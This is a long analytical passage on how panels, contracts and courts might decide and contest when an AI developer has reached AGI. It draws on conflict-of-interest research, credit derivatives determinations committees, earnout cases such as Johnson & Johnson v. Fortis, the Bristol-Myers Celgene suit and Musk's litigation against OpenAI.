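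Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A board could therefore declare AGI too early, or keep finding reasons why its systems fell just short, without any director lying or acting in bad faith.

This weakens penalties as a deterrent. Take the earlier example of a firm that would save $32 billion by declaring AGI and lose $20 billion if a court overturned the declaration. If the real chance of reversal is 70%, declaring loses $4.4 billion on average. A board that sincerely puts the chance at 50% expects to gain $6 billion, so it declares anyway. Moore and colleagues similarly criticize the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law that raised the penalties for accounting fraud, because heavier penalties rely on people knowing when their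 judgment has gone wrong.

### Who pays for bond ratings

Credit rating agencies are outside certifiers that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They have charged either the investors who use the ratings or the borrowers who issue the bonds. Standard and Poor's switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares its ratings before and after the switch with those that Moody's gave the same bonds.

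When S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. This wasn't an experiment, and S&P could have become more generous for another reason. But a general change of outlook should have raised its ratings for all bonds, and Jiang and colleagues found increases only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. The increases alone don't show which set of ratings was more accurate.

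Having the other side pay doesn't fully solve the problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) gives preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors favor their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. If Microsoft had paid for the AGI panel, we should have expected it to be slower to find AGI than one paid for by OpenAI. Joint payment would be fairer, but if each company also chose half the members, those members might behave like the buyers' and sellers' agents.

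### A panel that decides when contracts pay

The financial industry already has panels that decide whether a contractual trigger has occurred. A credit default swap pays the buyer if a particular borrower defaults or suffers another specified "credit event". Thousands of traders may hold swaps on the same borrower, so they all need the same answer about whether such an event has occurred. O'Malia (2025) writes in *Strengthening DC Governance* that unless traders all got the same answer, it would be impossible to clear these swaps, which means settling them through a central body. O'Malia is chief executive of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body.

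Regional Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees make the decision. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, wanted the market overhauled quickly. According to NZ Herald, executives of the largest dealers and fund managers met at Goldman Sachs headquarters and agreed on a system in which they would make the decisions themselves.

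ISDA (2016) lists 15 voting firms on each committee, ten dealers and five investors. ISDA serves as a non-voting secretary, three other firms act as consultants, and clearing houses observe. At least 12 of the 15 voting firms must agree to find that a credit event has occurred (ISDA, 2012). The ten dealers therefore need the votes of at least two investors to reach that finding, and any four voting firms can block it.

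If a question falls short of 12 votes, it goes to three outside reviewers. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) lists credit events among the questions that can go to review. NZ Herald found that only two questions had gone to review in six years. One question that fell short of 12 votes was whether government intervention at the Portuguese bank Novo Banco counted as a credit event. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* defended the committee and described the reviewers as independent, senior market figures.

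The outside review matters because a high voting threshold produces deadlocks. Suppose an AGI panel has five members, each with an independent 80% chance of being right. A simple majority would be right about 94% of the time. If four of the five had to agree, the panel would be right about 74% of the time, wrong less than 1% of the time, and deadlocked about 26% of the time. If a deadlock counted as a finding that AGI didn't exist, a party that wanted that result would need only two friendly members. Sending deadlocks to an outside reviewer removes this advantage.

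The firms on the committees can have a conflict of interest because they may stand to receive or owe the payout they are voting on. GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?* quotes a lawyer who wanted explicit rules on members' client relationships and their own positions. ISDA had no such rules at the time, and its spokesman replied that public votes and the high voting threshold protected the process.

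This reply has some merit. The committees do publish votes by name, and the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* shows how Goldman Sachs, Citadel, Elliott Management and other firms voted. But a public vote exposes a conflict only if outsiders also know what the firm holds. The high threshold works best when members' interests differ, and offers little protection if 12 of them would gain from the same answer. The firms' constant trading may be the better safeguard, because a dealer that gains from a strained reading of the rules this year could lose from the same reading next year.

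The criticism has led to some reform. ISDA (2024) commissioned an independent assessment of the committees' governance and membership, but told the reviewers not to examine the substance of any decision, so the assessment couldn't show whether conflicts had changed a decision. ISDA then proposed changes to reduce conflicts and improve transparency, and Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) described market support for most of them. In July 2025 the committees voted to create a separate governance committee. The draft in ISDA's *DC Governance Committee Charter Public Consultation* would let this new committee amend the determinations committees' rules.

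### Questions to ask about an AGI panel

The committees and the Gujarat experiment suggest four questions to ask about any AGI panel. The table also applies them to the panel in the October 2025 OpenAI–Microsoft agreement, as far as the published terms allow.

| Question | Gujarat experiment | Determinations Committees | 2025 AGI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays it? | Researchers assigned auditors at random; a central fund paid them | Dealers and investors in the market hold the seats | Unpublished |
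| What can it inspect? | Auditors took their own readings at the factory | Information that market participants supply | Unpublished |
| Can it act without the firm's declaration? | Yes, an audit was due every year | Yes, market participants can raise a question | No, OpenAI had to declare first |
| Does it publish its reasons? | No, reports went to the factory and the regulator | It publishes each member's vote | No published commitment |

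Outsiders could answer only the question about declarations from the published terms, and the answer was unfavorable.

The parties could agree on a list of acceptable experts when they sign their agreement and let an outside body draw the panel from it at random. They could also pay the fees into a fund in advance, so that neither could withhold payment after an unwelcome finding. It may also help if panel members don't know who nominated them. In the third experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents who never met their clients were biased by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for agents who did, although the difference could be due to chance.

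Access matters more for judging AGI than for judging defaults. A bankruptcy is a public event, so a committee can usually rely on what traders send it. The best evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company, which can prepare for an inspection. In Gujarat, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so factories could switch on their pollution controls for the day, whereas the colleges' visits were unannounced. An AGI panel should be able to test, at short notice, whatever model the firm's own staff are using, and to interview those staff.

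A panel that can act without a declaration needs someone to bring it questions. In the swaps market, traders on either side have a reason to do so, and the defaulting borrower cannot stop them. The lawyer GlobalCapital quotes worried that hedge funds might flood the committee with requests. An AGI panel would need a rule against frivolous requests too, such as a modest deposit that is refunded if the question is reasonable.

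Publishing the panel's votes on AGI isn't enough, because two members could both vote yes while interpreting the definition differently. Written reasons would show which jobs they counted, whom they compared the system with, and how much human help they allowed. The firm could ask the panel to remove trade secrets but shouldn't be able to block publication. Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's review of its risk report.

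### Why the evidence may not transfer

Finding members may be harder than this suggests. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more offered to take part than the researchers could use. Far fewer people can judge the most advanced AI systems. Many of them have probably worked for a developer or received money from one, or hope to, and experts from rival companies have their own conflicts of interest. Economists and employers could help judge what counts as valuable work, but they would depend on AI specialists to explain what the tests meant.

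The Determinations Committees seem to show that a panel can function even if its members have conflicts, but swap traders include both winners and losers from any payout, while AI researchers may share an interest. If a finding of AGI raised the value of the whole industry, members with shares in four companies might all favor that finding. Their errors then wouldn't be independent, and the five-member panel in the example would be little better than one person.

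The more serious problem is that nobody can check an AGI finding against a later measurement or outcome. Duflo and colleagues knew that auditors had filed false reports because the colleges had measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within days. Investors can eventually see which bonds default. A second AGI panel would provide only a second opinion, and if the two disagreed, we wouldn't know which was wrong. It would therefore be hard to pay members for accuracy or remove inaccurate ones, particularly since a panel might only ever make one finding.

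A partial solution is to test the panel itself. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. An outside body could do this with AI systems by giving the panel several unnamed models, including an older one whose performance in real jobs is already known and a deliberately weakened copy of the new one. Members who gave every model the same verdict would show that they weren't responding to the evidence.

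The panel could also make predictions that outsiders can check, such as how many of 50 listed jobs employers will give to the system within a year. Employers might be slow to adopt it for legal or personal reasons, so a poor forecast wouldn't prove that the finding was wrong. Even members who passed the blind test could misjudge what share of jobs counts as "most", because the test measures only whether they can tell a strong system from a weak one.

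## Court cases: missed milestones and who may contest a finding

No court has ruled on whether an AI system is AGI. But companies often make payments depend on a milestone that one of them controls, and courts have had to decide whether the company in control missed the milestone on purpose. Many of these disputes follow takeovers. The buyer pays part of the price at once and promises to pay the rest, called an earnout, if the business later reaches agreed milestones. Since the buyer then runs the business, it can save money by missing them. A firm that would take on new duties when it reaches AGI is in much the same position.

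### Johnson & Johnson's surgical robot

In February 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion more. The Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026) lists ten milestones for the additional payments. Eight required the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a robot for a particular kind of surgery, and two required a certain level of sales. The largest of the eight was worth $400 million and required clearance of Auris's main robot, iPlatform, for two abdominal procedures by the end of 2021.

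J&J was already developing a competing robot, Verb, so Auris asked it to commit to a level of effort. J&J agreed to pursue the eight clearances as hard as it usually pursued its own "priority" devices of similar potential, though it could consider ten factors, such as safety, regulatory difficulty and expected profit. It also agreed not to act with the intent to avoid a payment, and not to let the cost of the payments influence its business decisions.

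J&J didn't reach any of the milestones. Within days of completing the purchase, it set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb, and more than 80 Auris staff left their normal work to prepare for it. iPlatform won, but J&J merged the two projects anyway, although it had forecast that this would cause a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figures still included payment for every milestone. He wrote that the combination looked better once one considered what would happen to those payments.

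J&J also insisted on seeking its first clearance for a complicated stomach operation, though simpler procedures would have met the milestone. In April 2020 it wrote down the expected cost of all the milestone payments to zero, for an accounting gain of about $984 million. Two months later it stopped tying staff bonuses to the contract's milestones.

Auris's former shareholders sued that October through a representative, Fortis Advisors. After a ten-day trial, a Delaware judge awarded them more than $1 billion in September 2024. She found that J&J had broken its promise to work toward the milestones and had acted to avoid the payments. She also found that J&J had committed fraud over a $100 million milestone payment for another Auris robot. J&J's chief executive had described that payment as highly certain, while J&J did not disclose a patient's death in a related study or the FDA inspection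 that followed.

In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of this but reversed the award for the $400 million milestone. The contract required a "510(k)" clearance, a relatively quick route for devices that resemble one already on the market. After the purchase, the FDA told the companies that robots like iPlatform would have to use a different route for their first clearance. The trial judge had treated the two routes as equivalent because switching made little difference to time or cost. The higher court held that the parties had chosen "a binary, objective trigger" and that judges couldn't substitute another one.

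*Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, puts the reversed part of the award at about $300 million. The final judgment was roughly $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders.

The reversal shows the risk of making an AGI trigger depend on a named test. Suppose a contract requires a score of 90% on one version of ARC-AGI, and the designers then withdraw that version. A court that followed the Delaware decision might hold that no system can ever meet the trigger, even if both parties' experts agreed that the newer version was just as good.

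### Bristol-Myers Squibb's late approval

When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb bought its competitor Celgene in 2019, it gave Celgene's shareholders one contingent value right for each share, on top of cash and Bristol-Myers stock. Each right would pay $9 if the FDA approved three Celgene drugs by fixed dates, and nothing if any approval came late.

The FDA approved the first drug in time. It approved the second, a cancer treatment called liso-cel, about five weeks after the December 31, 2020 deadline. By then the rights had expired, and their owners lost about $6.4 billion.

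BioPharma Dive reported that the FDA had found problems at two sites where Bristol-Myers planned to make the drug. UMB Bank, the trustee for the owners of the rights, sued in June 2021. It claimed that Bristol-Myers had broken a promise to make "diligent efforts", partly by leaving necessary information out of its application. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Must Face $6.4 Billion Suit Over Celgene CVRs* (2022), the trustee alleged that the company had delayed on purpose to avoid the payment. The problems at the two sites are consistent with deliberate delay, but also with bad luck or incompetence.

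More than five years later, no court has decided which it was. The judge let the case proceed in 2022, and the parties then spent years arguing over whether UMB was the trustee. The contract let the registered holders of a majority of the rights replace the trustee. One central depository was the registered holder of nearly all the rights, but the investors who owned them had signed the papers for UMB's appointment themselves, without going through the depository. Bristol-Myers announced to holders that the appointment was valid, then challenged it nearly two and a half years into the lawsuit.

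The challenge worked at first. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Judge Jesse Furman had dismissed the case and told the bank it had "no one to blame for that result but itself". UMB filed a second suit. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025), Furman let UMB proceed with the part about the company's removal of the rights from the stock exchange.

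On August 13, 2026, the Second Circuit revived the original suit in *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers*, distinguishing standing from the capacity to sue. To have standing in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The owners of the rights had plainly suffered such an injury. Whether UMB was the right body to sue for them was a question of capacity, and Bristol-Myers had lost the chance to object by accepting UMB's appointment.

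An AGI contract could avoid this kind of delay by naming the people who may bring a dispute and giving the firm, say, a month to challenge their authority.

### From the test to the firm's conduct

Because the FDA was independent, neither side in these cases disputed its decisions or whether a milestone had been reached. But the buyer still controlled the work leading up to those decisions, so the parties argued about whether it had tried hard enough and why it had been late.

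We should expect the same if an independent body runs a prespecified test for AGI. A firm that would take on duties once it reached AGI could keep its best model out of the test or give the testers too little computing power. It could also divide one general system into several specialized products, none of which would pass alone.

A promise of effort would help. The firm should promise to submit its strongest model, released or not, for testing at fixed intervals and to help the testers get the best results from it. Copying J&J's promise to try to reach the milestones would be a mistake, because it would oblige a firm to build AGI as fast as it can in order to start its safety duties. The ban on decisions meant to avoid a payment is more useful, since a similar clause would forbid a developer to delay a test or split up a product to avoid a finding of AGI.

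Shareholders could prove that J&J had broken its ban partly because its chief financial officer had mentioned the payments in writing. Other companies' lawyers have presumably read the opinion, so future executives may be more careful. A board that sincerely persuades itself that its system falls short would leave no such message. It may be harder to keep evidence out of the accounts. J&J had to report its revised expectations to investors, and the shareholders sued six months later.

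How much the payment changes at the deadline also matters. Bristol-Myers saved $6.4 billion because of a delay of about five weeks. If the payment had instead shrunk by 2% for each week of delay, the company would have saved about $640 million and had much less reason to be late. An AGI contract could also reduce payments in steps, as a system passes more tests from a set.

Compensation alone is a weak deterrent. When a company breaks a contract, courts normally make it pay what the other side lost, without adding a punishment. A firm that withheld a finding would therefore owe, at worst, roughly what an honest finding would have cost it.

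These cases were also slow. The Auris shareholders waited more than five years for a final judgment. A court can add interest to a late payment, but a ruling that safety duties should have begun five years earlier would be nearly useless.

### Musk's request for a finding of AGI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. In early 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court and asked the judge to rule that GPT-4, then its best model, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He accused OpenAI of withholding that finding. Most of the board's members had changed after it briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and Musk alleged that the new board had every reason to delay the finding for Microsoft's benefit.

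Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI was weak. The model did well in professional exams, and Microsoft researchers had described it as an early and incomplete version of AGI. But passing a law exam is much easier than doing a lawyer's job for a year, and GPT-4 needed a person to direct nearly everything it did. It is hard to find a reading of "most economically valuable work" that it would have satisfied. Musk was also asking a court to interpret a licence he wasn't a party to.

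He withdrew the case in June 2024, before a judge had ruled on any of this. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) notes that he sued again in federal court a few months after the first filing. By the time this second case reached a jury, it was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Musk's lawyers argued that the $38 million he donated in OpenAI's early years had created the trust, and that OpenAI broke it by turning into a profit-driven business.

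AGI came up constantly at the trial because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but The Information reported that AGI "eluded direct discussion". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August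 2021 and August 2022, and jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates.

Musk said he would appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. She suggested that he would struggle on appeal because the timing was a question of fact.

The ruling therefore provides no evidence about whether OpenAI had reached AGI or whether a court could decide such a question competently. It does reveal a practical problem for anyone who accuses a firm of withholding a declaration. Musk said he had understood the extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. The accuser would face the same argument and find it harder to answer, because outsiders might first learn of an internal model's abilities years after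 it met the definition. And if the definition is vague, the firm can always point to an old product launch or interview and say it should have alerted them.

### Who else could go to court

Other people and institutions have their own routes to a court. Most of these routes reach premature declarations more easily than withheld ones.

| Who | Legal route | Premature declaration | Withheld declaration |
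|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Breach of contract | Yes, while its rights depended on AGI | Possible in theory, but it rarely had a reason |
| Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Charity law and their 2025 terms with OpenAI | Yes, if it harmed the nonprofit's mission or assets | Yes, if withholding broke a duty to the mission |
| Donors | Conditions attached to a gift | Only if the conditions cover it | Only if the conditions cover it |
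| Members of the public | Usually none | No | No |
| Investors | Securities law | Yes, including informal claims | Only if the firm's other statements were misleading |
| Competitors | False-advertising law | Yes, for false factual claims that cost them business | Almost never |

Microsoft had the simplest case. If OpenAI had declared AGI early under the older terms, Microsoft could have sued for its lost rights and obtained OpenAI's internal test results as evidence. But if the contract's wording left the decision to OpenAI's board, a judge might have asked only whether the board had decided honestly.

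Delaware precedents suggest how such a case might have gone, though a court in another state could have reasoned differently. LeGrow describes a dispute in which the drug company Glaxo owed royalties for as long as a patent claim remained valid. Glaxo gave up the patent to stop paying. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed this because the contract covered patents that Glaxo disclaimed, and said that the time to demand limits on such a right was during negotiations.

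OpenAI could have cited that decision. Microsoft could have answered that a declaration of AGI is a statement about a system and can be false, unlike the act of giving up a patent. LeGrow also explains that in other cases, Delaware courts have used an implied duty of good faith to restrain a party that abused discretion the contract gave it. In one case, a partnership could approve a deal based on an outside opinion about its fairness, and the plaintiff alleged that the opinion hadn't assessed what the partners actually received. Microsoft might have made a similar complaint if OpenAI's board had relied on experts who applied an easier standard than the agreed definition.

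Microsoft's ability to contest a finding did not prevent OpenAI from withholding a declaration, since Microsoft gained in most cases where one was withheld. Now that payments between the two companies no longer depend on AGI, Microsoft has little left to sue over.

#### The attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, so both states have authority over it. Their attorneys general could in principle challenge either a premature declaration of AGI or a withheld finding. They are more likely to challenge a withheld finding, particularly if the board ignored a duty to the public in order to protect the company's profits. A premature declaration that ended payments to Microsoft would have made the nonprofit's stake more valuable, so an official who protects charitable assets would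 have had little reason to object.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave both officials a chance to demand terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) doesn't mention who declares AGI, but several of its terms could matter:

- OpenAI's company must publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
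- Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a committee of the nonprofit's board twice a year.
- Disputes about the memorandum go to the state court in San Francisco.

Together these give California an argument for enforcing the stop-and-assist clause. If OpenAI refused even to consider whether a careful rival was close to AGI, the attorney general could argue that OpenAI wasn't using the principles it had promised to use. OpenAI would answer that it had promised to publish the Charter, not to obey every sentence of it. That might well succeed, because the memorandum contains no separate promise to stop competing. But California can at least make its argument in court, unlike a rival hoping for OpenAI's help.

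The information rights are weaker than they first appear because the notice requirement doesn't cover a finding of AGI. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of events such as a change of control or a change to its mission, and it pays for experts to help the attorney general review them. An official who suspected that OpenAI was withholding such a finding would have to find technical experts, and the money to pay them, elsewhere.

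California also has an interest in OpenAI's success. According to the memorandum, the company provides thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year of benefit to the state. The memorandum also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there. Even a conscientious attorney general would have to think about the local economy before accusing OpenAI of hiding AGI.

#### Donors and the public

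US charity law usually leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A donor who makes an outright gift gives up any claim to the money, and when a charity is meant to benefit all of humanity, no beneficiary has a better right to complain than anyone else. Also, if every donor or citizen could sue, a charity might spend its donations on lawyers.

There are exceptions. A charity's directors can usually sue, and so can a donor who reserved rights when making the gift. California's attorney general can also authorize a private person to bring a case in the state's name. Musk relied on the claim that his gifts came with conditions. In closing arguments, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said no evidence showed any restrictions on the gifts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The verdict on timing did not resolve that dispute.

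A future donor could avoid this problem by putting the conditions in writing. A foundation giving OpenAI's nonprofit $100 million could require the board to explain each year why it had or hadn't found AGI, and could reserve the right to sue if the board refused. These terms would cover both premature and withheld declarations, but only if OpenAI wanted the money enough to agree to them.

#### Investors and competitors

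Securities law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements that induced them to buy or sell. It covers informal claims as well as formal findings, so investors could sue over an interview that could not give rise to a contract dispute. The statement must be important to investors, and they usually have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. Greg Brockman's "for me personally, I do think we're there" would be hard to sue over because it was an opinion about a vague term. An investor would have to show that he didn't believe it or that he had concealed facts that undermined it.

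Securities law is less useful against silence. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that a company doesn't violate the main antifraud rule merely by saying nothing, although it may if the omission makes its other statements misleading. A company could therefore be liable if it told investors AGI was years away while its directors had test results showing otherwise, but probably not if it avoided the subject. Investors in the Bristol-Myers rights brought their own securities suits, which the courts also dismissed, according to Claims Journal.

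A competitor can sue over false advertising if it can show that a false claim of fact cost it customers or damaged its reputation. An invented test score in an advertisement would be such a claim, but "Welcome to the AGI era" is closer to ordinary boasting. A company that withholds a declaration usually has no advertisement to challenge. If it falsely advertised its system as less capable than it was, it would be unlikely to take customers from its rivals.

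### OpenAI's complaint of harassment

Today, only the attorneys general could plausibly expose a withheld declaration, and they may lack the time, money or will to do so. One remedy is to let more parties sue. Rival developers are obvious candidates, since they understand the technology, can afford lawyers and gain when a competitor suffers.

In its countersuit, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of "pretending to represent the public" while trying to slow a competitor. It listed hostile posts to his more than 200 million followers, a demand for corporate records that it called a pretext, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid" for its assets. It also said Musk had once favored a for-profit structure himself, as long as he controlled it. OpenAI's lawyers repeated the argument at the trial.

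Bloomberg reports that Musk sought as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit instead of for himself, so he could reasonably deny that he was suing for the money. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the restructuring, and either order could have helped xAI more than a payment.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors found Musk had sued too late, so they never reached OpenAI's defense that he had acted improperly himself by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt was therefore wrong to say after the verdict that the jury had confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk was right that the verdict hadn't settled the merits, but that means his own accusations remain unsettled along with OpenAI's.

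Even if Musk sued to hurt a competitor, his accusations might have been true. A rival's motive is a good reason to check its evidence carefully, but not to ignore it. People with the purest motives often have no access to a model or can't afford a long case. Musk's suit also helped outsiders by making public OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft.

The harm from bad suits could still be large. A firm facing a 1% chance of losing $134 billion has an expected loss of $1.34 billion, so it might pay a great deal to settle a weak claim. A suit can also do harm through its timing, for instance when a firm is about to sell shares. A plaintiff may also obtain the defendant's confidential documents as evidence, which is a particular problem when both are AI companies. In a separate case, xAI has accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets by hiring its staff. The lower court has dismissed that case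 twice, International Business Times reports, and xAI has appealed.

The other objection to wider standing is that judges and juries don't know enough about AI. This is partly right. Courts decide difficult technical cases with the help of expert witnesses, and the Delaware court followed the development of a surgical robot over several years. But that court had to decide whether J&J's managers had kept a promise, which judges have a lot of practice at, while the FDA was responsible for deciding whether the robot was safe. In an AGI case, the court would also have to decide the technical question, under a definition that specialists can't agree on.

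### Petitions to a panel

A narrower right would let a rival, an employee or an attorney general petition an expert panel to examine a named system, without giving them a right to sue. If the petition gave a plausible reason to think the system met the definition, the panel would obtain the evidence from the firm and publish a finding by a fixed date. Petitioners could also ask the panel to review a declaration that seemed premature, so the process could correct both missed milestones and premature declarations.

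Several limits would discourage misuse of the right to petition. The petitioner would not receive damages or see the firm's confidential material. The panel could decide only whether the system met the definition, so a rival couldn't use a petition to remove a chief executive or break up a company. The panel could also combine petitions about the same system and refuse to reopen a question without new evidence. A petitioner who knowingly made false claims would pay the firm's costs.

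These limits also reduce the reward for a good petition. A rival might still bring one, since it would benefit from a finding that imposed duties on its competitor. An employee or a small nonprofit would gain almost nothing and might have to pay for testing. The panel could repay a successful petitioner's costs, or pay a modest fixed reward from a fund that all the firms contribute to. It should also accept confidential evidence from staff.

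Another option is to have outsiders send their evidence to the attorney general, who would decide whether to petition. This would stop most harassment, but an official who was busy or friendly to the firm could block a good case. It would be safer to let outsiders go directly to the panel if the attorney general hadn't acted within, say, 60 days.

The time limit for a petition should run from the date the firm last used the system, rather than from the date the system first met the definition. Otherwise a firm could escape its duties by keeping a model secret for three years. A challenge to a published declaration can have a much shorter limit, since the date of the declaration is public.

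A contract between two companies could create all this for their own payments, but it couldn't easily give the public a right to impose duties on a developer that hadn't signed it. A legislature would have to create that right, or a state would have to require it as a condition of approving something the developer wanted. California and Delaware had that chance in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. California's memorandum contains no right to petition for a finding.

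Courts would still have to rule on whether the firm hid a model from the panel, gave the panel misleading results or delayed a test to avoid a finding. These are questions about what people did and why, similar to those the Delaware judge answered about J&J. The contract or law should also let a court impose a penalty larger than the amount the firm saved.
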